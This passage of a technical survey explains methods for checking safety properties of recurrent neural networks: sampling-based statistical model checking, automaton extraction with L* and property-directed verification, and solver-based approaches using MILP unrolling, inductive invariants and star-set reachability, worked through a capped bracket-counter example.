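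Solving the same equation for the number of runs gives $N \geq \ln\delta / \ln(1-p)$, the formula that Grosu and Smolka used to decide when to stop looking for a counterexample. To rule out a violation rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence, an analyst needs 299 runs without a violation.

The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is. If the true violation rate were 0.3% or higher, at most about one sample in 20 would contain no violations. The 95% isn't the probability that the true rate is below 0.3%, which would also depend on what the analyst knew about the network beforehand.

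A sample of this size can easily miss rare violations. If one run in 10,000 violates the property, 1,000 runs will contain no violations about 90% of the time. At a million runs a day, the same network would produce about 100 violations. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the analyst would need about three million runs without a violation.

### Runs without a length limit

A clean sample of 200-character runs doesn't rule out a violation at character 201.

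Daca, Henzinger and colleagues developed a sampling method for Markov chains that needs no fixed limit on run length. Their algorithm checks each run for signs that it has entered a bottom strongly connected component, a set of states that can all reach each other and that the run can never leave. A run of a finite Markov chain enters such a set with probability 1 and then keeps returning to all its states, so the algorithm can determine whether the run satisfies the property and stop early.

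The algorithm needs only the smallest transition probability in the system to test whether a run is trapped. If every transition has probability at least 0.01, for example, the chance that a run leaves a given state 459 times without taking a particular transition from it is below 1%. After enough visits to every state in a set, an undiscovered exit from the set is unlikely.

This works poorly for language models. A token may have a probability of one in a billion, so the run would need several billion visits to each state. If the state is the full text so far, the run never visits a state twice before the text ends. A length limit remains the practical choice for these models, and the sampled result then covers only runs up to that limit.

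### The result depends on the inputs

All these calculations assume that the sampled runs come from the distribution the analyst cares about. But when a network only reads its input, the transition system doesn't provide a distribution, so the analyst has to choose one.

According to *Uniform Sampling for Timed Automata*, Monte Carlo model checkers usually choose uniformly among the available transitions at each step. This doesn't necessarily make every run equally likely. Suppose one of two initial transitions ends the run immediately, and the other leads to ten further choices between two symbols. There are 1,025 possible runs, but the sampler picks the shortest run half the time. If only that run violates the property, the analyst measures a violation rate of 50%, although only about 0.1% of the possible runs violate it.

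The bracket counter with a cap of 3 shows how much the choice of inputs matters. Among strings of seven brackets, only "(((()))" makes it report that no bracket is open when one is. The violation rate therefore depends entirely on how often this string occurs:

| Source of the seven brackets | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| "(" and ")" equally likely | 0.78% |
| "(" has probability 0.1 | 0.0073% |
| Nesting never goes deeper than three | 0% |
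| A user who wants to cause the error | 100% |

When the brackets are equally likely, 1,000 runs contain about eight violations on average. When "(" has probability 0.1, a sample of 1,000 runs has about a 93% chance of containing no violations. Both estimates can be accurate for their own inputs, even though the network is the same.

If the analyst knows both distributions, they can sample from one and draw conclusions about the other. For example, they can sample both brackets with equal probability, so that violations are common, and then weight each violation by $0.0000729 / 0.0078125 \approx 0.0093$. This is the ratio of the string's probability when "(" has probability 0.1 to its probability when both brackets are equally likely. This method, importance sampling, gives a correct estimate on average and needs far fewer runs than waiting for a rare violation. But it helps only if the analyst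 can guess which inputs make violations more common.

Without such weights, the analyst can sometimes still put an upper limit on the violation rate in use. If no run is more than $c$ times as likely in use as in testing, the violation rate in use is at most $c$ times the rate in testing. With $c = 10$, a limit of 0.3% in testing becomes 3% in use. But $c$ can be very large for long inputs. If "(" has probability 0.1 in testing and 0.5 in use, a string of seven opening brackets is $5^7 = 78{,}125$ times as likely in use, which raises the limit above 100% and makes it useless.

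Monitoring after deployment can detect a change in the failure rate. Aichernig and Schumi tested a method called CUSUM, which adds up the evidence for a higher failure rate and raises an alarm when the total rises far enough above its lowest point. They made their counter less reliable after 1,000 increments, and the method detected the change after 345 runs. Such monitoring requires a way to recognise failures in use, and it raises an alarm only after some have occurred.

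An adversary doesn't have to draw inputs from a fixed distribution. If 1,000 sampled runs contain no violations, the violation rate could still be just under 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker trying random inputs would need only about 330 attempts on average to find a violation. If the network is deterministic, the attacker can then repeat that input to cause the violation every time.

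## Can an automaton learned from the network be checked in its place?

Testing a random sample of inputs shows how often a network violates a property, but not which untested inputs would cause a violation. If an algorithm can learn a small DFA that matches the network's outputs, the analyst can search all the DFA's runs, including runs longer than any test. The clustering methods in the second section build such automata from hidden vectors. Query learning builds them from the network's outputs on chosen inputs, and often needs no access to the network's internals.

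### How L* learns from queries

Dana Angluin published the standard algorithm, L* ("L-star"), in 1987. It learns a DFA for an unknown language, meaning a set of strings, from the answers to two kinds of query:

- **Membership query:** does the language contain the string $w$?
- **Equivalence query:** does this DFA accept exactly the strings in the language? If not, the answer includes a string on which the two disagree.

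The literature calls such a string a counterexample, but "disagreement" is clearer here because it need not violate any safety property.

L* records the answers in an observation table. Each row is a prefix $u$, each column is a suffix $v$, and the cell contains 1 if the language contains $uv$ and 0 if not. Prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, because adding some suffix gives a word in the language for one prefix but not for the other. L* constructs the Myhill–Nerode classes step by step in this way, as *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) explains.

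Take the bracket counter with a cap of 3, and suppose it accepts a string if its count ends at 0. L* proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with the empty prefix and the empty suffix. The counter accepts the empty string and ")" but rejects "(".
2. The row for "(" is new, so "(" becomes a second state. Adding one more symbol gives "((" and "()", whose rows match existing ones. The table is now closed, which means that every transition leads to a known state.
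3. L* proposes a DFA with two states, "none open" and "some open". The equivalence query returns "(()", which the DFA accepts and the counter rejects.
4. L* adds the suffix ")" as a column. The rows for "(" and "((" now differ, so "((" becomes a third state.

| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by ")" | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ( | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (( | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| ) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
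| | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (() | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ((( | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The DFA from this table still uses one state for counts of 2 and 3, so it wrongly accepts "((())". After L* adds the suffix "))", the prefix "(((" becomes a fourth state. The resulting DFA agrees with the capped counter on every string, and the algorithm stops.

For any regular language, L* returns the smallest correct DFA. The number of steps is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest disagreement. On the original, uncapped counter, L* never stops, because each DFA it builds is correct only up to some depth and the next disagreement adds another state.

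### A trained network as the oracle

An analyst can answer a membership query by running the network on the string, but equivalence queries are difficult. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav approximate the equivalence query with a second automaton, whose states are regions of the network's hidden space. Their algorithm explores this automaton and L*'s proposed DFA in parallel and records which DFA state each region corresponds to.

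If the network and the DFA classify a string differently, the algorithm returns that string to L*. One region may also correspond to two different DFA states. L* proposes only minimal DFAs, so some continuation must separate these two states. The algorithm adds this continuation to the strings that led to the region and runs the network on the results. If the DFA misclassifies one of these longer strings, the algorithm returns it to L*. If the DFA classifies them all as the network does, the region mixes vectors that behave differently, and the algorithm splits it as described in the fourth section.

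When the two automata disagree on a string, the network's output determines which one is wrong, so every state in the final DFA reflects an actual difference in the network's behaviour. However, the two automata may agree with each other and both differ from the network. To make this less likely, the algorithm starts with one accepted and one rejected string and makes its first split along ten dimensions at once.

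Extraction worked well on simple languages. Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct DFA for each of the seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds. They then trained 54 networks on random regular languages whose DFAs had five or ten states, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. In 36 cases they recovered exactly the language the network was trained on. They report accuracy by groups of three networks. In 16 of the 18 groups, the extracted DFAs agreed with the networks on over 99.7% of strings, even for strings of 1,000 symbols. Agreement in the other two groups was 92% to 94%. In one of them, the algorithm had accepted a two-state DFA for a language that needs five states.

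They also tried harder languages, with a limit of 400 seconds. All the networks had classified their training strings perfectly, and those in the last three rows had also scored 100% on separate test sets.

| Language | Extracted DFA | An error found in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets among letters | correct up to depth 8 | accepts an unbalanced string |
| Digits 1 to 5 in order, among letters | 118 states | accepts "aca11" |
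| Simple lists in JSON, a data format | 441 states | accepts "[S," |
| Simple email addresses | 134 states, nearly random accuracy | accepts "25.net" |

Random sampling, used in place of the second automaton, reached only depths 2 and 3 on the bracket networks in the same time. On the email network, it found no disagreement other than the string supplied at the start.

A correct DFA for the JSON lists needs only a few states, so most of the extracted DFA's 441 states describe the network's mistakes. Extracting a DFA is therefore harder when a network has generalised badly, although such networks most need checking.

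The result for the digits shows that a short time limit can hide a fault in the network. L* proposed the correct automaton for the intended language after 9.5 seconds, and the search needed another 85 seconds to find the counterexample "aca11". An analyst who stopped after a minute would have accepted that automaton and missed the network's fault.

### Learning first and checking afterwards

An analyst can run a model checker on an extracted DFA, but the result may not hold for the network. Let $R$ be the set of strings the network accepts, $P$ the set the property permits, and $H$ the set the DFA accepts. The analyst wants to know whether $R \subseteq P$, but the model checker tests whether $H \subseteq P$. As the fourth section explained, the DFA may accept a violating string that the network rejects, or reject one that the network accepts.

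Random sampling can at least limit the difference between $R$ and $H$. Angluin proposed answering equivalence queries by testing the DFA on strings drawn independently from a distribution $D$. If the DFA passes, it is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) copy:

$$P_{x \sim D}\,[\,x \in R \oplus H\,] \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{with confidence at least } 1-\delta.$$

Here $R \oplus H$ contains the strings that only one of the two accepts. By the same calculation as for clean runs in the previous section, a DFA with an error above $\varepsilon$ passes $m$ tests with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Each new equivalence query is another chance to accept a wrong DFA, so the $i$-th query uses

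$$m_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right)$$

strings. This limits the chance of error at query $i$ to $\delta/2^i$, and these chances sum to at most $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the first query takes 530 strings and the second takes 600.

A small $\varepsilon$ doesn't prevent false alarms. Mayr and colleagues trained a network on runs of a cruise controller, and it misclassified only 0.09% of 16,000 test strings. They checked the rule that the driver can't brake before accelerating. Seven extractions finished in time, but all of them exceeded the limit on the number of states, and five of the resulting DFAs violated the rule. They then generated two million strings to look for a real violation and found none that the network accepted.

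### Checking each hypothesis along the way

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* combines learning and checking in one loop:

1. L* proposes a DFA from its membership queries.
2. A model checker looks for a string that the DFA accepts and the property forbids.
3. If there is one, the algorithm runs the network on it. If the network accepts it too, the algorithm reports a violation and stops. Otherwise, the string goes back to L* as a disagreement.
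4. If the model checker finds nothing, the algorithm samples strings and looks for one that the network accepts and the DFA rejects. Such a string goes back to L*. If there is none in the sample, the algorithm reports that the property holds.

A reported violation is always real, because the network has accepted the string. The positive verdict relies on sampling. By step 4, the strings in $R$ but not in $H$ probably have a total probability below $\varepsilon$. These include every forbidden string that the network accepts, since $H \subseteq P$. The DFA needn't be an accurate copy of the network, because it may accept strings that the network rejects, as long as the property permits them.

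In *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (2022), Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues compared this method with two alternatives. They generated 30 random DFAs with up to 30 states and five letters, and trained an LSTM on each to at least 95% training accuracy. Each of their 138 specifications permitted every string the original DFA accepted and some others, so any violation was an error the network had made in learning.

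| Method | Violations found | Average time | Average length of counterexample | Average queries to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Learning first, then checking | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Learning an accurate copy first was clearly the worst option. Its DFAs had 319 states on average, compared with 26 for the property-directed method.

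The comparison with random sampling is less clear, because sampling found 13 more violations. Sampling was slower on average, but this may be largely due to the sample size. Khmelnitsky and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to 0.0005 and used Hoeffding's formula, which requires 16.6 million runs without a violation before sampling can report that a property holds. The formula for equivalence queries requires about 16,600. If the 16 checks that found no violation all ran until the ten-minute limit, they account for about 70 seconds of sampling's 92-second average. The property-directed method's more certain advantage is that its counterexamples are short and therefore easier to understand.

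The choice of strings in step 4 also affects how many violations are found. When Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the experiment with a five-minute limit, drawing random letters led to 94 violations, and using the current DFA to generate strings led to 109. A search that used the network's output to favour strings near the boundary between acceptance and rejection led to only 30.

Checking a DFA can reveal a violation long before the DFA resembles the network. In *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues trained seven networks to recognise contact sequences, which are chains of people who met one after another. The networks averaged 99% accuracy on test data. The specification ignored the times of the meetings and required only that each person in the chain had met the next. The property-directed method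 found a violation in every network from a DFA with two states. Each violation was a pair of people who had never met. The method took 0.41 seconds on average, whereas learning the DFA first and then checking it took 656 seconds. Random sampling was nearly as fast, at 0.48 seconds, but one of its counterexamples was 71 people long.

The same method can check robustness around a particular input. The strings that differ from a given string in at most five places form a regular language, so the analyst needs only one copy of the network to check whether it accepts them all. Over a two-letter alphabet, a string of 500 symbols has more than 250 billion such variants. In tests on two simple languages, the property-directed method took 15.7 seconds on average, and randomly altering the string took 24.0 seconds. Both methods reported that the networks were robust.

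### From one counterexample to a family

A learned DFA can also show that a counterexample belongs to a larger pattern. In one of Khmelnitsky and colleagues' examples, the network wrongly accepted "abcee". In the DFA, the string "abce" is a loop that leads back to the initial state. This suggests that the network might accept any number of repetitions, so they tested the strings

$$(abce)^n e \quad \text{for } n = 1, \dots, 100.$$

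The network accepted all 100, and the specification forbade them all. Repeating a loop like this is called pumping.

To automate it, they split each counterexample into a beginning $w_1$ and an end $w_2$ and looked for loops $\ell$ at the state that $w_1$ reaches in the combination of DFA and specification. They then ran the network on $w_1 \ell^n w_2$ for $n$ from 1 to 100. If more than 20 of these 100 strings violated the specification, they called the pattern a "faulty flow". They found faulty flows for 81 of the 109 counterexamples.

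Pumping explains the capped counter's fault. The learned DFA has a loop at count 3, where another "(" changes nothing, and the counterexample "(((()))" goes through this loop once. Repeating the loop gives every string of four or more opening brackets followed by three closing ones. The counter ends at zero on all of these strings, even though each has at least one bracket still open. For a trained network, the tests confirm the pattern only up to 100 repetitions, and the DFA may not match the network beyond that.

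### Learning only the violations

Mayr and colleagues use L* to learn the set of violations, $R \setminus P$, rather than the network's language. This set contains the strings that the network accepts and the property forbids. To answer a membership query, the algorithm runs the network on the string and checks the string against the property. The property therefore doesn't have to be represented as an automaton. It can be any program that returns yes or no, including another network or a checker for a rule that no DFA can express, such as correct bracket matching at every depth.

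If L* returns a DFA that accepts nothing, and this DFA has passed its equivalence query, then

$$P_{x \sim D}\,[\,x \in R \setminus P\,] \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{with confidence at least } 1-\delta.$$

If the DFA accepts at least one string, the network certainly violates the property. L* marks a state as accepting only if the table contains a 1 for some prefix that leads there, and a 1 means that the network accepted a string that the property forbids. The analyst can read that string from the table. The rest of the DFA only approximates the set of other violations.

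The set of violations may not be regular, in which case L* might never stop. Mayr and colleagues therefore limit the number of states and the length of queries. If the algorithm reaches a limit while its DFA still disagrees with $k$ of the $m$ strings in the last sample, the guarantee holds for any error bound above

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{1}{m-k}\ln\frac{\binom{m}{k}}{\delta}.$$

For a perfect result on 600 strings with $\delta = 0.01$, this gives 0.0077.

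They tested the method on several kinds of network:

| Network | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets of one type, 100% test accuracy | accepts only correct strings | no violation in samples of up to 240,000 |
| Brackets of two types, 99.6% test accuracy | accepts only correct strings | violation in one of five runs at the loosest setting |
| Online shop, 100% test accuracy | no purchase with an empty basket | violation after 1 to 4 seconds on average |
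| Computer logs, 98.35% test accuracy | rejects symbols seen only in abnormal logs | violation after 1 to 6 seconds on average |
| Cruise controller, 99.91% test accuracy | no braking before accelerating | no violation in samples of up to 67,000 |

The training data for the online shop deliberately included faulty sequences, and the method confirmed that the network had learned them. For another rule, which forbids two purchases in a row, the method took 37 to 81 seconds on average to find the first violation, depending on the settings, whereas learning a DFA of the whole network took 8 to 36 seconds.

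The log network had missed no abnormal logs in a test set of 33,600 logs, but it still accepted some logs with symbols that had appeared only in abnormal logs. It accepts a log if the log's total probability is above $2 \times 10^{-7}$. Each symbol multiplies this probability by a number below 1, so a short log can pass even if it contains an unlikely symbol.

### What "no violation" covers

The algorithm can miss violations. For the network with two types of bracket, it found none in four of the five runs with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.005$, although the network does violate the rule. This is consistent with the PAC guarantee, because the violations may have a total probability below 0.005.

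When the algorithm finds no violation, it has in effect only tested random strings. Its initial table contains only zeros, so its first DFA accepts nothing, and the equivalence query then samples strings to look for a violation. If it finds none, the algorithm stops, and the result is only as strong as the clean samples in the previous section. Learning helps only after a violation has turned up, by describing what other violations there might be. Property-directed verification can do more here, because its DFA describes the network itself and may lead the model checker to a violation that random strings would rarely hit.

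All these guarantees also depend on $D$. If the sampler draws letters at random and ends the string with probability 0.1 at each step, only about 0.46% of its strings have more than 50 symbols. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the network could violate the property on all of those longer strings and still satisfy the guarantee.

Mayr and colleagues also checked a network that recognises a DNA pattern called the TATA box. The network should accept a sequence only if A and T outnumber C and G in a certain region, and they found no violation of this rule in 105,967 random strings of 50 letters. A network that rejected every random string would also pass this test, so the result gives little information about behaviour on real human DNA.

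### Networks that output probabilities

L* needs yes-or-no answers, but many networks output probabilities. The analyst can apply a threshold, as with the logs, or learn a weighted finite automaton instead. Such an automaton has a matrix $E_\sigma$ for each symbol $\sigma$, an initial row vector $I$ and a final column vector $F$. It assigns to the string $w_1 \dots w_n$ the number

$$I \cdot E_{w_1} \cdot E_{w_2} \cdots E_{w_n} \cdot F.$$

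In a probabilistic automaton, the weights are probabilities, so each row of each matrix sums to 1.

Suppose a network estimates the probability that a film review is positive. Its automaton has two states, "leaning positive" with an output of 0.9 and "leaning negative" with an output of 0.2, and starts in the positive one. The word "dull" moves the automaton from positive to negative with probability 0.6, and from negative to positive with probability 0.1. The automaton's estimate is $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.48$ after "dull" and 0.354 after "dull dull".

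*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* describes a method by Ayache and colleagues that extracts weighted automata without equivalence queries. A method by Okudono and colleagues does use these queries. It resembles L* and uses regression on the network's hidden space to decide which strings to test first.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue that exact learning is too expensive for natural language. They cluster the network's output probabilities and count transitions. Even so, most of the transitions are missing. One of their datasets, a collection of news texts, has 205,927 words in total and a vocabulary of $m = 20{,}317$. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the $i$-th most common word appears in proportion to $1/i$. The median word then appears about

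$$\frac{2 \times 205{,}927}{m \ln m} \approx 2$$

times. For half the vocabulary, the matrix therefore rests on no more than about two observed transitions, and most of its rows are empty.

Wei and colleagues fill an empty row so that the automaton stays in its current state with some probability and otherwise follows the transitions that the same word caused in similar states. This makes the automaton match the network's outputs more closely, but the added transitions are guesses, so a model checker's result for the automaton may not hold for the network.

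### Large and infinite alphabets

L* has to test every symbol in every state, so the number of tests grows with the size of the alphabet. If the symbols were real numbers, its observation table would need infinitely many rows.

Symbolic automata avoid this by labelling transitions with conditions such as "the input is above 0.5". *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) extends an algorithm for learning them to automata that produce an output at each transition. For the automata it can learn, the algorithm infers the conditions from a finite set of "essential" input characters. *Active Learning of Symbolic Automata Over Rational Numbers* (Hagedorn, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) extends L* to conditions on rational numbers, so it can be applied to time series.

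Other rules depend on whether two symbols are the same, such as "the user who logs out must be the one who logged in". Register automata can express these rules because they store a symbol and compare it with later ones. *Learning Automata with Name Allocation* (2025) studies how to learn nondeterministic register automata and describes the main difficulty in this area as representing infinite data by finite means.

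In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle learn automata with conditions on their transitions from trained networks. They collect runs of the network, arrange them in a tree, and label each transition with an interval that covers the numbers observed there. They then merge states that agree on acceptance and have similar hidden vectors. They test the method on Tomita grammars modified so that numbers between 0 and 10 replace one symbol and numbers between −10 and 0 replace the other.

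On the numerical versions of the grammars, the resulting automata agreed with the networks on 63% to 99% of strings, averaging about 82%. On the original two-symbol grammars, five of the seven automata agreed with their networks completely. Most of the errors on the numerical versions were strings that the network accepted and the automaton rejected, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a safety check. These made up as much as 37% of all strings for one grammar. Slimi and colleagues attribute them to using too few runs (1,000 per grammar).

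Nesting is a separate problem because no DFA can match brackets at every depth. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) learn visibly pushdown grammars, which correspond to automata with a stack. Each symbol's type determines how the stack changes. An opening bracket adds an item and a closing bracket removes it, so a finite description covers every depth.

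An earlier algorithm, VPL*, needed access to a recurrent network's internal state to answer equivalence queries. da Silva and Yovine answer these queries by PAC sampling instead, so their version also works on transformers. They point out that VPL* queried only well-formed sequences, so it could not detect a network that accepts a badly formed one such as "())(". Their algorithm estimates how far the network deviates from a visibly pushdown grammar and learns some of its behaviour on badly formed sequences.

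### The vocabulary of a language model

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a far larger alphabet than those in these experiments, most of which had between two and 38 symbols. L* would need 50,000 membership queries just to find the successors of its initial state. With 100 states and ten suffixes, its table would have about 50 million cells, and filling each one would require running the model on a text. The property-directed method needed about 28,000 queries for an alphabet of five letters.

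Symbolic conditions work well for numbers because nearby numbers often have similar effects, but tokens have no such order. An analyst can group tokens by their role in the property, for example as "opens a quotation", "closes a quotation" and "other", and then learn an automaton over those three symbols. But the model may react differently to two tokens in the same group. The analyst would have to show that it doesn't, or accept a result that holds only for the tokens they tried.

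The sampling distribution is a problem too. Ten tokens drawn at random almost never form a sentence, so a PAC guarantee for random strings hardly applies to ordinary text. Sampling real users' text would help, but would still leave out attackers' prompts.

Even with a small alphabet and a good sample, the automaton may be too large to learn. The automaton for the JSON network needed at least 441 states, although the language had only eight symbols and no nesting, because L* cannot ignore the network's small mistakes and had to add states for them. A language model's behaviour is likely to contain many more such irregularities.

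## Can the network's own equations be checked instead of an abstraction?

Query learning needs only a network's outputs. An analyst who also has the weights can write the network's equations as constraints and use a solver to check whether any input leads to a violation. A proof then covers every input in the chosen range and does not rely on samples or a learned model. Long computing times have limited these methods to small networks and mostly to short runs.

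### Unrolling the loop

A recurrent network that reads $n$ symbols does the same calculation as a feed-forward network made of $n$ copies of it, each passing its hidden state to the next. Replacing the loop with copies is called unrolling.

Most of the copied network consists of weighted sums, which are already linear. A ReLU unit, $h = \max(0, z)$, is linear only in two pieces, so the encoding gives it a binary variable $d$ that selects the piece:

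$$h \geq 0, \quad h \geq z, \quad h \leq z + M(1-d), \quad h \leq Md.$$

If $d = 1$, these constraints force $h = z$, and if $d = 0$, they force $h = 0$. The constant $M$ must be at least as large as any possible value of $h$ or $-z$. Linear constraints over real and whole-number variables form a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), for which commercial solvers exist.

For two steps of the bracket counter, let $b_t$ be 1 if symbol $t$ is "(" and 0 if it is ")", so that $x_t = 2b_t - 1$. With $h_0 = 0$ and $M = 10$, the constraints are:

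$$h_1 \geq 0, \quad h_1 \geq x_1, \quad h_1 \leq x_1 + 10(1-d_1), \quad h_1 \leq 10d_1$$

$$h_2 \geq 0, \quad h_2 \geq h_1 + x_2, \quad h_2 \leq h_1 + x_2 + 10(1-d_2), \quad h_2 \leq 10d_2$$

To check that at most one bracket is open after two symbols, the analyst adds the negation, $h_2 \geq 2$. The solver returns the counterexample $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, which is the string "((". To check that at most two are open, the analyst adds $h_2 \geq 3$ instead. Then $d_2$ must be 1, so $h_2 = h_1 + x_2$ and $h_1$ must be at least 2. But that requires $d_1 = 1$, which makes $h_1 = x_1 \leq 1$. The constraints therefore have no solution, and the property holds for all four strings.

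If $M$ is too small, the solver can produce a false proof. With $M = 1$, the last constraint keeps $h_2$ at or below 1, which excludes the real run on "((". The solver would then wrongly report that two brackets are never open at once.

### Bounded runs of an agent

*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian et al., 2019) applies unrolling to a recurrent network that controls an agent. At each step the network takes an observation of the environment as input and outputs an action, which changes the environment. The paper checks two kinds of LTL formula: that a condition holds after exactly $k$ steps, and that one condition holds until another does, within $k$ steps. The formulas can't nest temporal operators.

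They tested a network with 16 hidden units, whose task is to keep a pendulum upright, on runs of one to eight steps. The pendulum starts upright or slightly to the right, and the property limits how far to the left it may be at the end. With three steps and a limit of π/70 (about 0.045 radians), the solver found a violation in which the network applied the same force at every step and the pendulum reached −0.046 radians.

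Akintunde and colleagues compared two ways of unrolling. The first multiplies every input by its weights at the start and carries the results forward, which here takes 16 numbers per future input. The second carries the raw input forward, which is two numbers, the pendulum's angle and speed. For eight steps, the second needed 4,970 variables instead of 11,130. Its slowest check took 32 seconds, compared with 693 for the first.

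Within the chosen number of steps, the method is sound, meaning that any property it proves does hold, and complete, meaning that it always reaches a verdict. But the verdict applies to a simplified pendulum, because a small ReLU network approximates the real, nonlinear equations of motion. To prove the property for the real pendulum, the analyst would have to bound the approximation error and let the simplified pendulum's motion vary by any amount within that bound.

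The network's action depends on everything it has observed, so Akintunde and colleagues unroll it again from the beginning at every step. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) avoids this by keeping the previous hidden state as variables, so each step adds just one copy of the network.

Hosseini and colleagues speed up this recursive encoding with bound propagation, which calculates an upper and a lower limit for each unit, step by step. Bound propagation is fast and sound but incomplete because it ignores relations between units. Their example is a recurrent unit with the update

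$$z' = \max(0,\ z + y_1 - y_2), \quad y_1 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1), \quad y_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2),$$

where $z$ starts at 0 and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Taken separately, $y_1$ can be as high as 1 and $y_2$ as low as 0, so the upper limit on $z$ rises by 1 at each step. After three steps it is 3, which is too high to prove that $z \leq 2$. In fact $y_1$ is never larger than $y_2$, so $z$ stays at 0 forever. The MILP keeps both equations and proves the property.

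The limits still help the solver. In this example they show that $x_1 + x_2$ is never negative, so the ReLU in $y_2$ never changes its input and needs no binary variable.

Hosseini and colleagues compared the three approaches on a simulated moon lander, controlled by a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units. The property limits the lander's tilt after a given number of steps. The ranges cover three different limits:

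| Steps | Unrolling | Recursive encoding | Recursive encoding with bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 414–440 s | 26–29 s | 0.2–15 s |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

They describe the gain from bound propagation on longer runs as around an order of magnitude, but at ten steps the gain is a factor of 3.5 to 4.

### Invariants instead of copies

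Even the recursive encoding adds a copy of the network for each step. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz use a single copy for any number of steps. They treat the previous hidden state and the step number $t$ as extra inputs. An inductive invariant then bounds the hidden state as a function of $t$.

For the bracket counter, a suitable invariant is "before symbol $t$, the count is at most $t - 1$". It holds before the first symbol because the count is 0. If it holds before symbol $t$, it also holds before the next one, because a symbol adds at most 1. A solver can check this implication on one copy of the network. The analyst then needs one more query to prove that the count never exceeds 20 in the first 20 steps. In that query, $t$ is between 1 and 20 and the previous count is at most $t - 1$.

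The algorithm has to find the invariant itself. It searches for linear bounds of the form $\alpha(t-1)$, and for a single unit it finds the slope $\alpha$ by binary search. If the slope is too low, the bound isn't an invariant, and if it is too high, the bound doesn't imply the property. When a layer has several recurrent units, the proof of each unit's bound relies on the others' bounds. Loosening one bound can therefore invalidate another, so the algorithm uses a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) to choose all the slopes together.

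The method is sound but incomplete. The single copy may start from hidden states that no input can produce, so a reported violation may be spurious.

Jacoby and colleagues tested the tool on six speaker-recognition networks, each with about 220 neurons, at most eight of them recurrent. They asked whether changing each input number by up to 0.01 could make the second-ranked speaker overtake the first. The inputs were 25 random vectors, each repeated for 2 to 20 steps, rather than recordings of speech. The tool reported a proof for 1,919 of the 2,850 queries (67%) and reached no verdict on the others. The median time was 5.4 seconds. On a smaller network, it handled 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool hadn't finished after 24 hours.

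The tool proved fewer properties for longer runs. Its limits keep rising with $t$, but the hidden values usually don't.

### Following sets of states

Another way to avoid copies is to calculate the set of all hidden states the network can be in after each step. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, represent these sets as star sets. A star set contains every point formed by adding a weighted combination of fixed vectors to a centre, with linear constraints on the weights. Every bounded polytope (a region with flat faces) can be written this way, and weighted sums are easy to compute on star sets.

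The difficulty is again ReLU. Suppose the bracket counter could take any number from −1 to 1 as input. After the first input, $h + x$ ranges from −1 to 1. ReLU leaves the positive half unchanged and maps the negative half to 0, so the exact method has to follow two sets. With $n$ hidden units, there can be up to $2^{nT}$ sets of hidden states after $T$ steps.

The number of sets that actually arise depends heavily on the input. For one input to the small speaker network, Tran and colleagues counted 3 sets after 5 steps, 34 after 10, 377 after 15 and 4,181 after 20, and the 20-step check took 378 seconds. Several other inputs produced only one set after 20 steps, and the check took a few hundredths of a second. At the same growth rate, the first input would produce about 8 billion sets after 50 steps.

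To prevent this growth, the relaxed version of the method covers both pieces with one triangle. If $z$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the triangle is

$$h \geq 0, \quad h \geq z, \quad h \leq \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the relaxed version allows $h$ to be as high as 0.5 when $z = 0$, although the true value is 0. The exact version is sound and complete for a fixed number of steps, while the relaxed version is only sound. The analyst can also choose how carefully to calculate $l$ and $u$. For the network with two layers of four recurrent units, the most careful setting proved robustness for 21 of 25 inputs after 20 steps and took 509 seconds on average. The fastest setting proved it for 12 and took 0.43 seconds.

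The exact method also cast doubt on the earlier results. Jacoby and colleagues had reported that the small network was robust for all 25 inputs, but Tran and colleagues found violations for 12 of them at 20 steps. When Tran and colleagues raised the permitted change from 0.01 to 1, the invariant tool still reported that every input was robust.

Part of the disagreement may arise because Jacoby and colleagues asked only whether the second-ranked speaker could overtake the first, while Tran and colleagues asked whether any speaker could. The unrolling tool had also agreed with the invariant tool on every query about this network. But the result for a change of 1 is hard to explain without an error in the tool or in its queries. Running the network on the reported counterexamples would show whether they are real. In any case, a proof that a method is sound does not rule out bugs in the program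 that implements it.

### Runs of any length

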